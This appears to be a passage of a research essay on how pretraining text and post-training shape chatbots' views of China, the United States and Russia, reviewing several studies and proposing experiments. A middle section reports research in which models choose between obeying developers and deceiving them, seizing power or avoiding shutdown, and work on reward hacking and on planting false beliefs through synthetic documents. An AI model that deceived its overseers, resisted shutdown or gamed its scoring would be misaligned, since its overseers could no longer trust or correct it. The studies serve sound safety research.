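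Unscripted Chinese news articles about similar subjects had a smaller effect than the scripted ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scripts' repetitive wording, because scripted articles may also flatter the government more. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China. The experiment therefore supports the idea that text about a country changes a model's answers about that country, but it gives little evidence that praise for one government makes a model hostile to its rivals.

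The experiment's design made a large effect more likely. The state text came late in training, and models tend to retain what they saw last. In ordinary pretraining, the same text would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. The effect shrank when Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples into Chinese, and commercial chatbots go through far more post-training than this model did. The 80 percent figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. But in a separate test, the share of answers that GPT-4o rated as positive about China also rose. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model, led to the same conclusions.

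### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial chatbots, so they compared the chatbots' answers in different languages. A model that answers in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese training text, so state media should influence its Chinese answers more than its English ones. In a preregistered study, they asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from which prompt. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

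The researchers also ran a larger comparison in which language models judged the answers. The gap between languages was wider for the more capable models. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer 88 percent of the time for Claude Opus and 69 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese. Prompting in Chinese had no consistent effect on how favourably models described the United States or Britain.

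Chinese state media may make the Chinese answers more favourable to China, or critical English text, including forum posts, may make the English answers less favourable. The comparison measures only the gap between the languages, which either effect could produce. The developer may also matter more than the language. On the same questions, DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99 percent of prompts, in both English and Chinese. That difference could come from training text, post-training or Chinese regulation.

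To find out whether ordinary users would encounter the same slant, Waight and colleagues collected 822 real ChatGPT prompts in Chinese and 130 questions from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Answers were again more favourable in Chinese than in English. In a small sample of Chinese users' political prompts, nearly half asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay, and only 30 percent asked for information or an opinion. A slant could therefore reach people who read this writing but never used the chatbot.

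The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the local answers were about as favourable as the English ones or somewhat less. The pattern held when the comparison language was Spanish instead of English, and it held for three of the four models when the comparison language was Chinese. This is only a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways, including how much their citizens write online.

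Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state media control best fits all six. Co-author Margaret Roberts stressed in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the results are not evidence that AI companies set out to please these governments. According to the university, the results also hold for the latest models. The researchers repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country comparison on models that were new when the paper came out, but not the training experiment, so the causal evidence still comes from models released in 2023 and 2024.

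### What models learn from text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models from scratch, at about $35,000 each, rather than adding text to a finished model. They varied the amount and tone of the training text about AI to find out whether a model trained on many accounts of AI systems misbehaving becomes more likely to misbehave itself.

The researchers tested the models on short scenarios in which an AI can either do what its developers want or choose a "misaligned" action, such as deceiving them, seizing power or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, based on *AI 2027*, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained after a keyword filter removed most discussion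 of AI, which made up about 9 percent of the data. The rest were trained on ordinary web text plus documents written by language models, in which AI systems behave badly or well. These documents made up about 1 percent of the text when the researchers added them throughout training. They matched 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back another 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to scenarios the documents didn't match.

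The table gives the share of cases in which each model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in the training data | Base model, matched scenarios | Base model, held-back scenarios | After post-training, matched scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Negative documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Negative documents added in the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 45% |
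| Negative documents added in a short final stage | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Positive documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The filtered model is the most relevant one, because the text the researchers removed was real web text and presumably included forum posts about AI. Its lower rate suggests that online discussion of AI makes models expect worse behaviour from AI systems. But the filter removed friendly and neutral discussion along with the alarming kind, so the alarming discussion may not be the cause. Adding negative documents throughout training raised the rate by only six points on the matched scenarios, to about what random guessing would give, and made no difference on the others. Positive documents had a large effect on both sets of scenarios.

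After post-training, negative documents could raise or lower the rate, depending on when the model saw them. The model that saw them throughout pretraining ended at 27 percent, below the 35 percent of the model trained on ordinary text. Models that saw them late stayed about ten points above the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they did not test this.

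Forum speculation is spread throughout pretraining, like the negative documents that eventually lowered the rate. A model might therefore learn hostile claims about China during pretraining and still become less hostile than other models if its developer later trained it against hostility. The slant that Bladon and Bent measured appeared mainly after post-training, which is another reason not to infer a chatbot's views directly from its pretraining text.

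Tice and colleagues measured models' predictions of how an AI assistant would behave, and the prompts for the base models described them as AI systems. None of the scenarios tested predictions about a country. A question about Beijing requires a model to describe something other than itself, and models have seen far more factual text about China than about AI systems that face shutdown, so the effect on beliefs about countries could well be smaller. The researchers also trained only one model for each condition, used English text and two-choice questions, and worked with models far weaker than today's best.

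In another of their experiments, stories with admirable AI characters had much less effect than short, article-like documents that described directly what an AI did in a difficult situation. If the same is true of text about countries, *AI 2027* itself may influence models less than the many posts that restate its claims as predictions.

### Partisan forums and planted beliefs

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained language models further on partisan text, including Reddit posts, and measured the models' positions on social and economic questions. They concluded that models have political leanings that reinforce the polarisation in their training text. These leanings also affected systems built on the models to detect hate speech and misinformation. Unlike most later work, the experiment used real forum posts, but it measured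 political leanings rather than beliefs about foreign countries, and its models were tiny by 2026 standards.

In later experiments, researchers plant a specific false belief in a model. They have another language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, then train the first model on them. According to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), safety researchers now use this method widely, for example to build models with known faults to test their tools on.

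In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the chat model Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the model relied on the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns and, in another test, warned the model in the prompt that its recent training had included something false. Most of the beliefs survived. The fragile ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. Planting worked better for claims that the model had considered more probable before the training.

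Many forum claims about rival AI programs are easy to instill in a model because they sound plausible and little in the training data refutes them. Slocum and colleagues included claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, for example that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The model often relied on such claims after training, but it had already rated many of them likely beforehand, so the training documents don't fully explain the result. For the more plausible claims, far fewer distinct documents worked about as well if each was repeated more often.

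Beliefs from training seem to be more durable than beliefs from a prompt. For *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained 25 models on one false fact each, using 10,000 documents per model. These models resisted push-back better than models that had read the false fact in their prompt, even when the prompted models had learned to accept facts given that way. Text in a prompt can still have a large immediate effect. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), replacing one Reddit opinion in the prompt with an opposing one changed the probability of a model's choice by 56 percentage points on a housing question, 40 on energy and 28 on work. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore pick up forum opinions that had no influence on its training.

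Forum users often react to events without stating the beliefs behind their reactions. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained six open models, with roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters, on such reactions. On types of question left out of training, the models' answers moved 14 to 23 points towards the underlying beliefs. The result hardly changed when the researchers dropped the test questions most similar to the training material. A language model trained on a thread full of angry replies to news about a Chinese model might therefore learn an assumption about China that nobody in the thread states.

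A planted account doesn't always affect what a model does later. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find those flaws. They hoped a model with this belief could learn to reward hack without starting to misbehave in other ways, but the documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. The models in *Believe It or Not* did use their planted facts in practical tasks. A concrete fact may therefore transfer more easily than an interpretation of what some behaviour means, and much forum speculation about Beijing is interpretation.

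Neither experiment with Llama 3.3 70B shows how post-training would affect a belief, because the researchers added their documents after the model had been trained for chat. The synthetic documents also all supported the same account, unlike posts in forum threads.

### Would forum speculation have the same effect?

Waight and colleagues hypothesize that an institution influences models most when it produces a large amount of a particular kind of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in the country concerned. A smaller study of vaccination schedules, in which language again seemed to matter, provides some support.

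Forum speculation is a tiny part of all training text, but its share of the text on a given topic may matter more. State text was rare in the Chinese part of CulturaX but made up almost a quarter of the documents on some political subjects. The comparable figure for forums is their share of all English text about Beijing's AI plans, which is unknown but could be large because English-speaking writers infer what Beijing does not say about AGI.

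The experiments give a rough idea of how much text is enough. The scripted news that changed Llama 2's answers totaled at most 3.3 million tokens, and *Believe It or Not* used 20 million for each claim. A hundred copies of Gwern's comment would total about 100,000 tokens. A claim repeated by thousands of users could reach the larger amounts, but it would be less concentrated than in the experiments. Repetition can also make up for a weak source, at least within a prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models chose between conflicting tables from a government registry and from social media users, and repetition could outweigh the source's credibility. Telling the models to consider both credibility and repetition only partly corrected this.

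Forums differ from state media most in consistency. Newspapers that print a script all make the same point in the same words, while forum users argue. A model that has learned from both sides of an argument, as on Lovely's page with Gwern's comment, can continue either side, and the wording of the prompt may determine which. This makes the model less likely to hold a fixed hostile belief, but also easier to lead. An analyst who assumes a race when asking a question may get an answer based on the same assumption.

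Disagreement between writers does not cancel out the assumptions they share. Jacob Helberg and Gwern gave opposite answers on whether China is racing, but both treated China as a single actor and discussed its AI program mainly in relation to America's. A model could learn these assumptions from both of them. Varied wording would not prevent this, since Slocum and colleagues found that a diverse set of documents instilled a belief more effectively than paraphrases of a single text, provided that all the documents supported the same claim.

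Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on contradictory text in which each mathematics problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50 percent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59 percent, though smaller models did not prefer it. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of every size gave the correct solution between 44 and 49 percent, so they did not filter out the false rule at all. In a further test with a differently constructed rule, they did so slightly.

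By analogy, scattered mistakes about Chinese AI might partly cancel out in training, while a false premise that most writers share would remain. For political claims, it is doubtful that even the scattered mistakes would cancel out, because there are no general rules for working out what the Chinese government wants. The steps of a mathematical solution do follow such rules, and a model can learn them from other problems.

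English forums don't meet the language condition, because English is the most common language in training data and belongs to no single country. Forum posts about China therefore compete with English news, scholarship and reference works. Any influence they have might reach more languages than that of Chinese state media, which was strongest in Chinese and in languages that share many tokens with it, such as Japanese. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) trained two multilingual models towards particular political positions. The models' opinions shifted in all five Western languages tested, with no significant differences between languages on most issues. This training came after pretraining, so the result is only indirect evidence that a slant from English forums would also appear in German or French. If it did, comparing a model's answers in English, German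 and French would not reveal it.

Chinese text about American AI fits the conditions better. Chinese is scarcer in most training sets, most of its speakers live in one country, and the government there can make newspapers use the same wording. If Waight and colleagues are right about the conditions, a chatbot is more likely to repeat the claim that American calls for caution are meant to contain China when answering in Chinese than it is to repeat a forum's theory about Beijing when answering in English. Their training experiment casts some doubt on this, since scripted news affected answers about other countries much less than answers about China. But they chose those articles because the state had scripted them, regardless of subject, and articles about American AI might have a stronger effect.

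## Does the slant come from pretraining or from later training?

The strongest case against pretraining as the source of the slant comes from Bladon and Bent, who compared the base and chat versions of seven open models. Most of the chat models took sides between countries far more than their base models did, and Bladon and Bent concluded that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. If they are right, forum speculation matters less than the example conversations and ratings that companies use after pretraining.

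### Seven models before and after post-training

The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and come from three Western and four Chinese companies. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios of 13 types, including border skirmishes, cyber attacks and export controls on technology, and tested them with 28 pairs of countries.

Each type of scenario has two versions. The country named first is the aggressor in one and the defender in the other, so a model that always blames aggressors doesn't look hostile to whichever country comes first. The paired questions, about which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably, guard against answers that depend only on position or wording. Bladon and Bent kept a scenario if the preference flipped between the two questions in at least 70 percent of the 42 combinations of model and language. This coherence filter left 31 of the 79 scenarios. A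 50 percent threshold left 75, and the effects were in the same direction.

The table gives each model's favourability towards China in English, in log-odds. The base scores marked "about" follow from the other figures that Bladon and Bent report.

| Model | Maker | Base model | Chat model | Shift on the maker's side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba, China | −0.15 | +2.91 | Yes |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu, China | −1.47 | −0.10 | Yes |
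| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan, China | −0.25 | +0.17 | Yes |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI, China | −0.47 | −0.72 | No |
| Llama 3 | Meta, US | about −0.2 | −0.96 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 | Google, US | about −0.25 | −1.01 | Yes |
| Mistral | Mistral AI, France | −0.73 | −2.77 | Yes |

Qwen's base model had no clear preference, while its chat model favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. No other Chinese model ended up clearly favouring China.

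In six of the seven families, the shift matched the maker's side, towards China for Chinese companies and away from it for Western ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight (p = 0.125), so the count is weak evidence by itself. A test that also weighs the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. But Qwen and Mistral account for almost two-thirds of the total, and Mistral's base model hardly ever answered A or B.

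The match also concerns only China. Mistral's chat model disfavoured France when prompted in English (−1.46) and favoured it only in French (+0.45). *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 released models, half American and half Chinese, refuse to help users gain power or take it from others. It found no link between a model's slant and its maker's country. Models from both countries refused requests to weaken Americans and their allies somewhat less often than requests to weaken the Chinese and theirs. However, the study tested no base models, and refusing a request differs from judging who was in the right.

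Bladon and Bent also replaced the real countries with invented ones, some with names that sounded Chinese, English, Arabic or Slavic. Qwen's chat model rated Zhaodong highest (+0.88) and Bretherland lowest (−1.03), while Mistral's rated Bretherland highest. The models can't have read about the conduct of invented countries, so the preference for Zhaodong doesn't depend on particular claims about China. It requires recognising that the name sounds Chinese, which a model presumably learns in pretraining.

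Qwen's slant was strongest on sovereignty disputes (+4.95) and weakest on technology export controls (+0.54, or less than 2 to 1), the type of dispute closest to rivalry over AI. It favoured China by over +4.3 against Japan or the United States, but by only +0.78 against Indonesia. When Bladon and Bent told it to answer as neutrally as possible, its score on the "more justifiably" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37, which still favoured China.

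### How neutral are the base models?

All six base models that Bladon and Bent call near-neutral lean slightly against China. Mistral has the lowest score, −0.73, which means odds of about 2 to 1, but this score is the least dependable of the six. Yi's score of −0.47 means odds of about 1.6 to 1. Prompts in Chinese raised the scores of all seven base models, by 0.06 to 0.81. Both patterns probably come from pretraining, since base models have normally had no post-training. The translations may also have contributed to the higher scores in Chinese, because a language model wrote them.

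The exception is GLM, whose base model leaned against China by more than 4 to 1 before post-training brought it almost to neutral. Bladon and Bent suspect that the published base model had already learned from instruction data, so they excluded it from their claim that base models are neutral. But they still counted GLM among the six models that shifted toward their maker's country. Without GLM, five of six models shifted that way, and p rises to about 0.22.

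A forced choice can also miss a slant altogether. Bladon and Bent asked the seven chat models to explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Six still leaned the same way as before, but the size of the lean changed a great deal. Gemma went from −1.01 to −4.65 and Qwen from +2.91 to +0.84. GLM, which looks neutral when it answers at once, leaned against China at about 12 to 1 after reasoning. A forced choice without reasoning may miss a similar slant in a base model.

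Larger models may behave differently from these seven, and judging who acted justifiably is a different task from predicting what Beijing will do with AI. The scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and semiconductor policy, the topics on which Chinese companies' models show the strongest preferences.

### Chinese content rules

Chinese regulations give companies a reason to adjust their models' politics after pretraining. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), rules from 2023 require AI services to "uphold core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national security or undermines national unity. Before launching a public service, a company must submit a set of 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse or stay within approved limits on at least 90 percent of them, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of the harmless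 ones. The company must also maintain a list of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 AI services had registered under these rules.

Training on approved answers is a direct way to pass such a test, though a company could also filter its pretraining text or block keywords outside the model. CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most sensitive topics, material about China displaced much of the answer in 24 percent of cases in English and 59 percent in Mandarin. The models answered most questions about technology normally. They ran on third-party servers that may add their own instructions, so CEIAS's results can't show that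 post-training was responsible.

The rules apply to every Chinese company, so they can't explain why Qwen ended at +2.91 and Yi at −0.72. They concern loyalty to the Chinese state and, as CEIAS describes them, don't require a model to call America's AI program aggressive. Bladon and Bent don't claim that Alibaba set out to make Qwen favour China. Training a model to be helpful or cautious could shift its view of countries by accident.

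### Other biases at each stage of training

Researchers need a model's intermediate versions, called checkpoints, to find when a slant appears during training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its OLMo models. No published study seems to have tested these checkpoints with two-country scenarios, but several have tracked other biases across them.

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. If the model kept giving the same answer, they asked again in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called the bias deep if the answer persisted and shallow if it didn't. Deep biases affected 9.8 percent of the questions after pretraining and 12.6 percent after all post-training, while shallow biases grew from 8.0 to 38.9 percent.

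Post-training can produce a robust slant, even if it usually doesn't. Qwen's preference for China held across most types of scenario and several wordings of the question, yet the base model didn't show it. This doesn't fit the analogy between model beliefs and deep biases, which are similar because a belief, by definition, holds across wordings and contexts. By that analogy, most beliefs about rival AI programs would date from pretraining, and many slants that appear later would vanish when someone rephrased the question.

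Vo and colleagues also report that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones. Further training reduced deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow biases by 10.3. But both fell by about 40 percent of their starting level, so the training was about equally effective in proportion.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) shows that comparing checkpoints can trace a change to a single training stage. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, a preference for harmless options stayed flat while the model trained on example conversations, then jumped when it trained on pairs of better and worse chat answers. A related model, trained at the same stage on pairs of reasoning traces instead, showed no jump. The difference seems to come more from the content of the preference data than from the training method.

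*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked social stereotypes through more than 780 checkpoints. In OLMo 2 1B, the stereotypes formed in the first 7 percent of pretraining and changed little afterwards. The paper also compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B before and after post-training. This model is a smaller relative of the one whose view of China changed so much, but its stereotypes about gender, race and profession changed in strength by less than 10 percent. If Alibaba trained both sizes in a similar way, its post-training affected judgements about countries far more than it affected ordinary stereotypes.

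*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that about 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents sampled took a political side, compared with 2.5 percent of the post-training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in both stages, but by more in the two post-training sets (4.5 to 1 and 6.3 to 1) than in the pretraining sets (from 1.7 to 1 up to 2.6 to 1). On policy issues, OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its chat versions, but more weakly. The models' positions correlated strongly with their training data, but all the datasets leaned in much the same direction, so the correlation can't show which stage caused the models' slant.

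The closest experiment on forum text used 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, up to 25 percent of the total. The base model trained on 10 percent 4chan scored 49.5 out of 100 on one toxicity test, compared with 41.4 for the model trained on none. After both models received the same preference training, the 4chan model scored 27.5 and the other scored 38.9. Li and colleagues suggest that the forum text gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training could suppress more easily.

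Training on human ratings may not reduce speculation about Beijing the way it reduces abuse. Raters recognise abuse and mark it down, but few could tell whether China is about to steal an American model, so they might give a high rating to a polite, confident claim that it is.

### Installing, revealing or selecting a slant

Post-training may install a preference that the base model lacks. Qwen is the most likely example, because its base model put 99.8 percent of its probability on A and B but had no clear preference. The experiments on pretraining text are consistent with this. Waight and colleagues found that extra state media in pretraining changed a model's answers even after identical post-training, but they did not show that ordinary web text gives a model a strong slant.

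Post-training may also reveal a preference that was already in the base model. A base model imitates many writers, and their views may roughly cancel out when it answers a bare question. Post-training teaches the model to answer as a single assistant with a single view. If this explanation is right, the chat model should lean the same way as the base model, only further. The three Western models and Yi fit this pattern, leaning slightly against China before post-training and more strongly afterwards, but Qwen and Baichuan reversed direction.

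A third possibility is that the base model learns several accounts of China, from state newspapers, hostile forum threads and academic articles, and post-training makes one of them the default. Before post-training, the model continues whichever account the prompt resembles. This would explain how Qwen could move so far, and why a Chinese-sounding name was enough to bring out its preference. Pretraining text would then matter even when the base model looks neutral, because it supplies the accounts. A forum's theory about Beijing could become the default answer in one company's chat model and rarely appear in another's.

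Selection fits both sets of experiments best, but it needs a direct test. A researcher could give a base model the same scenario twice, first as an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper and then as a post on an American forum. If the model has learned both accounts, its answers should differ widely, and a little post-training toward either account should make the model give that one consistently.

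A method that Yahia and colleagues used could help distinguish a preference created in post-training from one the base model already had. They scrambled a chat model's internal representation of the words that name a group, which weakened the model's stereotype of that group. They then copied in the corresponding internal state from the base model. This restored the stereotype about as well as the chat model's own state did, so post-training had left the representation largely intact. If the same procedure failed to restore Qwen's preference for China, that preference probably came from post-training.

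### An experiment with and without forum text

To measure what forum speculation contributes, researchers would have to change that text and nothing else. They could start with Magnusson, Tai and colleagues' *DataDecide* (2025), a public collection of 1,050 models trained on 25 data mixtures, in 14 sizes and with three random seeds. One of the mixtures is Dolma without Reddit. Yahia and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter model trained on it and found that removing Reddit barely changed stereotype scores, which went from 56.2 to 56.3 percent on one benchmark and from 61.0 to 60.4 on another, where 50 means no preference. But they used one seed, the model had no post-training, and none of the questions concerned AI. The text that replaced Reddit could also be on any subject.

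A proper test would need a training set with forum posts from 2024 onwards, because Dolma's Reddit archive ends before DeepSeek's rise. Researchers would pretrain three versions of one model. They would train the first on the full set. For the second, they would replace forum speculation about American and Chinese AI with news and scholarship on the same subjects, matched for length, date and country. For the third, they would replace it with forum posts about something else. Comparing the first two versions would separate the effect of forum speculation from the effect of training on any text about AI rivalry. Comparing the first and third would show whether the speculation matters when no other text on the subject takes its place.

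Each version needs several training runs, because differences between random seeds could easily hide a small effect of forum text. Yahia and colleagues found that scores for nationality stereotypes varied by almost 9 percentage points across ten Pythia models that differed only in their seed. Training three versions with three seeds each would cost about $315,000 at the price Tice and colleagues paid for each of their models.

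Another problem is that forum posts about Chinese AI make up only a tiny fraction of any training set. If that amount had no effect, the researchers would need to train extra versions of the model with ten or a hundred times as many of these posts to find out whether any amount does.

All versions would then go through the same post-training, with the same examples in the same order. The examples about China and the United States would be balanced so that post-training doesn't add a slant that hides the effect of the forum text. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) took a similar approach, keeping the earlier post-training stages balanced between two groups and varying only the last.

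The researchers would put the same questions to every version after each stage, and calculate for each stage

effect of forum text = belief with forum text − belief with matched replacement

The belief could be measured as the log-odds a model gives to a claim such as "Beijing has started a crash program to build AGI". Because all versions of the model share the same post-training, any reliable difference between the chat models must come from the pretraining text.

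| Effect in the base model | Effect in the chat model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Similar | Forum text shapes the belief and post-training leaves it alone |
| Clear | Near zero | Post-training removes or hides the belief |
| Near zero | Clear | Post-training brings out a difference that the question missed in the base model |
| Near zero | Near zero | This amount of forum text has no measurable effect |

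In the last case, the chat models might still share a hostile view of China, but that view would have to come from other pretraining text or from post-training.

### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Data attribution tools try to identify the training documents behind a particular answer, in the simplest case by searching for matching text. Vo and colleagues searched OLMo 3's example conversations for the sources of 1,590 biased answers. In one case they found a conversation in which the assistant suggests 42 as a random number, which is also the number the model gives most often. For most answers no single example stood out, probably because many examples contributed. A belief about Beijing that thousands of posts support would be just as hard to trace to one page.

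Other tools use the gradients that guide training to estimate how much an answer's probability would change if one document had slightly more weight in training. Researchers can add up these estimates by source to compare the influence of forums, newspapers and official documents, even when no single page matters much. The results are approximate, and producing them requires access to the model's parameters and training data, so outsiders can't use these tools to study the leading closed chatbots.

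A cheaper method works with word counts. Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly the training text associates two words, x and y, with their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

The association score between two words is positive when they occur together more often than chance would predict. Models tended to prefer the stereotypes that had stronger associations in their training text, and this correlation was already present after 2,000 training steps. Researchers could compare how strongly "China" is associated with "steal" in forums and in newspapers. But they would be counting a post that rejects the accusation the same way as one that makes it.

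Researchers could also make the experiment with forum text cheaper by using attribution to find the posts with the highest estimated influence. They would remove those posts from one version of the training data, remove the same number of randomly chosen posts on the same subject from another, and train a model on each. If the two models gave the same answers about Beijing, either attribution had identified the wrong posts or no small group of posts was responsible for the slant.

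## How do released models describe the United States, China and Russia?

Researchers who can't retrain a chatbot can still audit it by asking it the same questions many times and counting the answers. An audit shows what users get, which is the combined result of pretraining, post-training and any instructions the company adds, so it can't show how much of a slant comes from forum text. Most audits find that American and European models describe China and Russia less favourably than the United States, and that questions in Chinese get answers more favourable to China. No published audit seems to include questions about AI programs.

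### Votes in the UN Security Council

Choi and colleagues compared models' answers with what the five permanent members of the Security Council, each of which can veto a resolution, had done. They used 722 Council records, including 66 drafts that the Council did not adopt, and tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral's 22-billion-parameter Small model and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B.

In the test with the clearest right answers, the model voted on the 66 drafts as one country's representative. The score rose by up to one point when the model's vote was more supportive than the real one and fell by up to one point when it was more opposed.

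| Country | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −30.0 | +9.2 | +4.0 | +7.0 |
| Russia | −30.0 | +1.8 | −4.8 | +1.5 |
| United States | +16.0 | +21.0 | +24.5 | +22.3 |
| Britain | +20.2 | +21.3 | +19.8 | +13.2 |
| France | +17.2 | +19.0 | +17.0 | +13.5 |

Only GPT-4o-mini predicted much more obstruction from China and Russia than there had been. The other three models slightly overestimated China's support and were roughly right about Russia on balance, although errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. All four predicted too much support from the Western members, and in the three models other than GPT-4o-mini, this accounted for most of the unequal treatment. Part of it may come from a general tendency to predict yes votes, since the models also slightly overestimated support from most of ten elected members, such as Japan and Ghana.

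Two other tests produced rankings. In one, the models chose which of two members was more "uncooperative" or "irresponsible" in each of eight Council functions. In the other, they ranked all five members by their contribution, or the harm they did, on seven topics. Choi and colleagues built reference rankings from the votes on the failed drafts. In these, China came first on six of the seven topics, and the United States came fourth or last on all seven. Every model ranked China lower than the reference rankings did on at least six topics, and the United States higher on at least six.

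Much of this imbalance is built into the comparison, because a model can misplace a first-place country only by ranking it too low. A model that ranked the five countries at random would, on average, put China too low on about five topics and the United States too high on about five. The real results are more lopsided than that. Votes are also a narrow measure of cooperation, because a government can vote for sanctions and then fail to enforce them.

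The same problem hides how poorly the models rated Russia. Choi and colleagues call the bias against Russia mild because the models gave it the same rank as its votes did in five of the eight functions. But its votes already put it last in those five, so the models could not have ranked it lower. In the other three, all four models ranked Russia lower than its votes did.

The slant was faint in ordinary writing. The models' neutral headlines about the failed drafts were slightly closer in wording to headlines written against Russia than to ones written in its favour, while for France they were closer to the favourable ones.

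### Which country cast the veto?

For another test, Choi and colleagues took resolutions that the Council had adopted, which means that no permanent member had vetoed them. They told each model that a resolution had failed because of one member's veto and asked which member had most likely cast it. Their counts give these shares of answers:

| Country named | Mistral Small | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 | GPT-4o-mini |
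|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 89% | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| United States | 3% | 11% | 32% | 60% |
| China | 5% | 18% | 12% | 2% |
| Britain or France | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Choi and colleagues count any concentration on one country as bias, since nobody vetoed these resolutions. But they prompted the models as if somebody had, and the five permanent members are not equally likely to have done so. Russia, counting the Soviet Union, has cast the most vetoes, followed by the United States. Britain and France last used theirs in 1989. China's vetoes this century have mostly come together with Russia's, so China is a less likely answer to a question about a single veto. A well-informed diplomat would probably also name Russia or the United States nearly every time.

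The wording of the question also exaggerates the result, because it asks only for the most likely country. A model that gives Russia a 45 percent chance and the United States 40 percent on every resolution would name Russia every time. Mistral's 89 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model gives Russia an 89 percent chance.

The United States has used most of its recent vetoes on resolutions about Israel and the Palestinians, while Russia has used many of its own on Syria and Ukraine, so a fair inference should still depend on the resolution's subject. Mistral named the United States in only 3 percent of cases, so either very few of the resolutions were ones the United States might block, or the subject had little effect on the model's answers. GPT-4o-mini named the United States most often here, yet made Russia far too obstructive when it simulated Russian votes. A general bias against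 Russia would not produce both results.

The totals alone don't show whether the answers reflect a stereotype or Russia's record. Researchers could start by sorting the existing answers by subject, which requires no new tests. They could also tell the model that Russia had written the resolution itself. The model should then mostly stop naming Russia if its answers were based on the evidence, but would name it almost as often as before if they came from a stereotype.

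Another check would use drafts that a single member vetoed, preferably after the model's knowledge cutoff so it can't remember the outcome. The model would estimate the probability that each country cast the veto. If it gave Russia an average of 80 percent on drafts where Russia had cast half the vetoes, it would be overestimating Russia's share. Finally, researchers could replace the five members with invented countries that have the same voting records. If the model blamed "Country A" as often as it had blamed Russia, the voting record would explain its answers. If it blamed Country A much less often, Russia's name would be affecting the answers, though the name also carries knowledge about Russia that a voting record leaves out.

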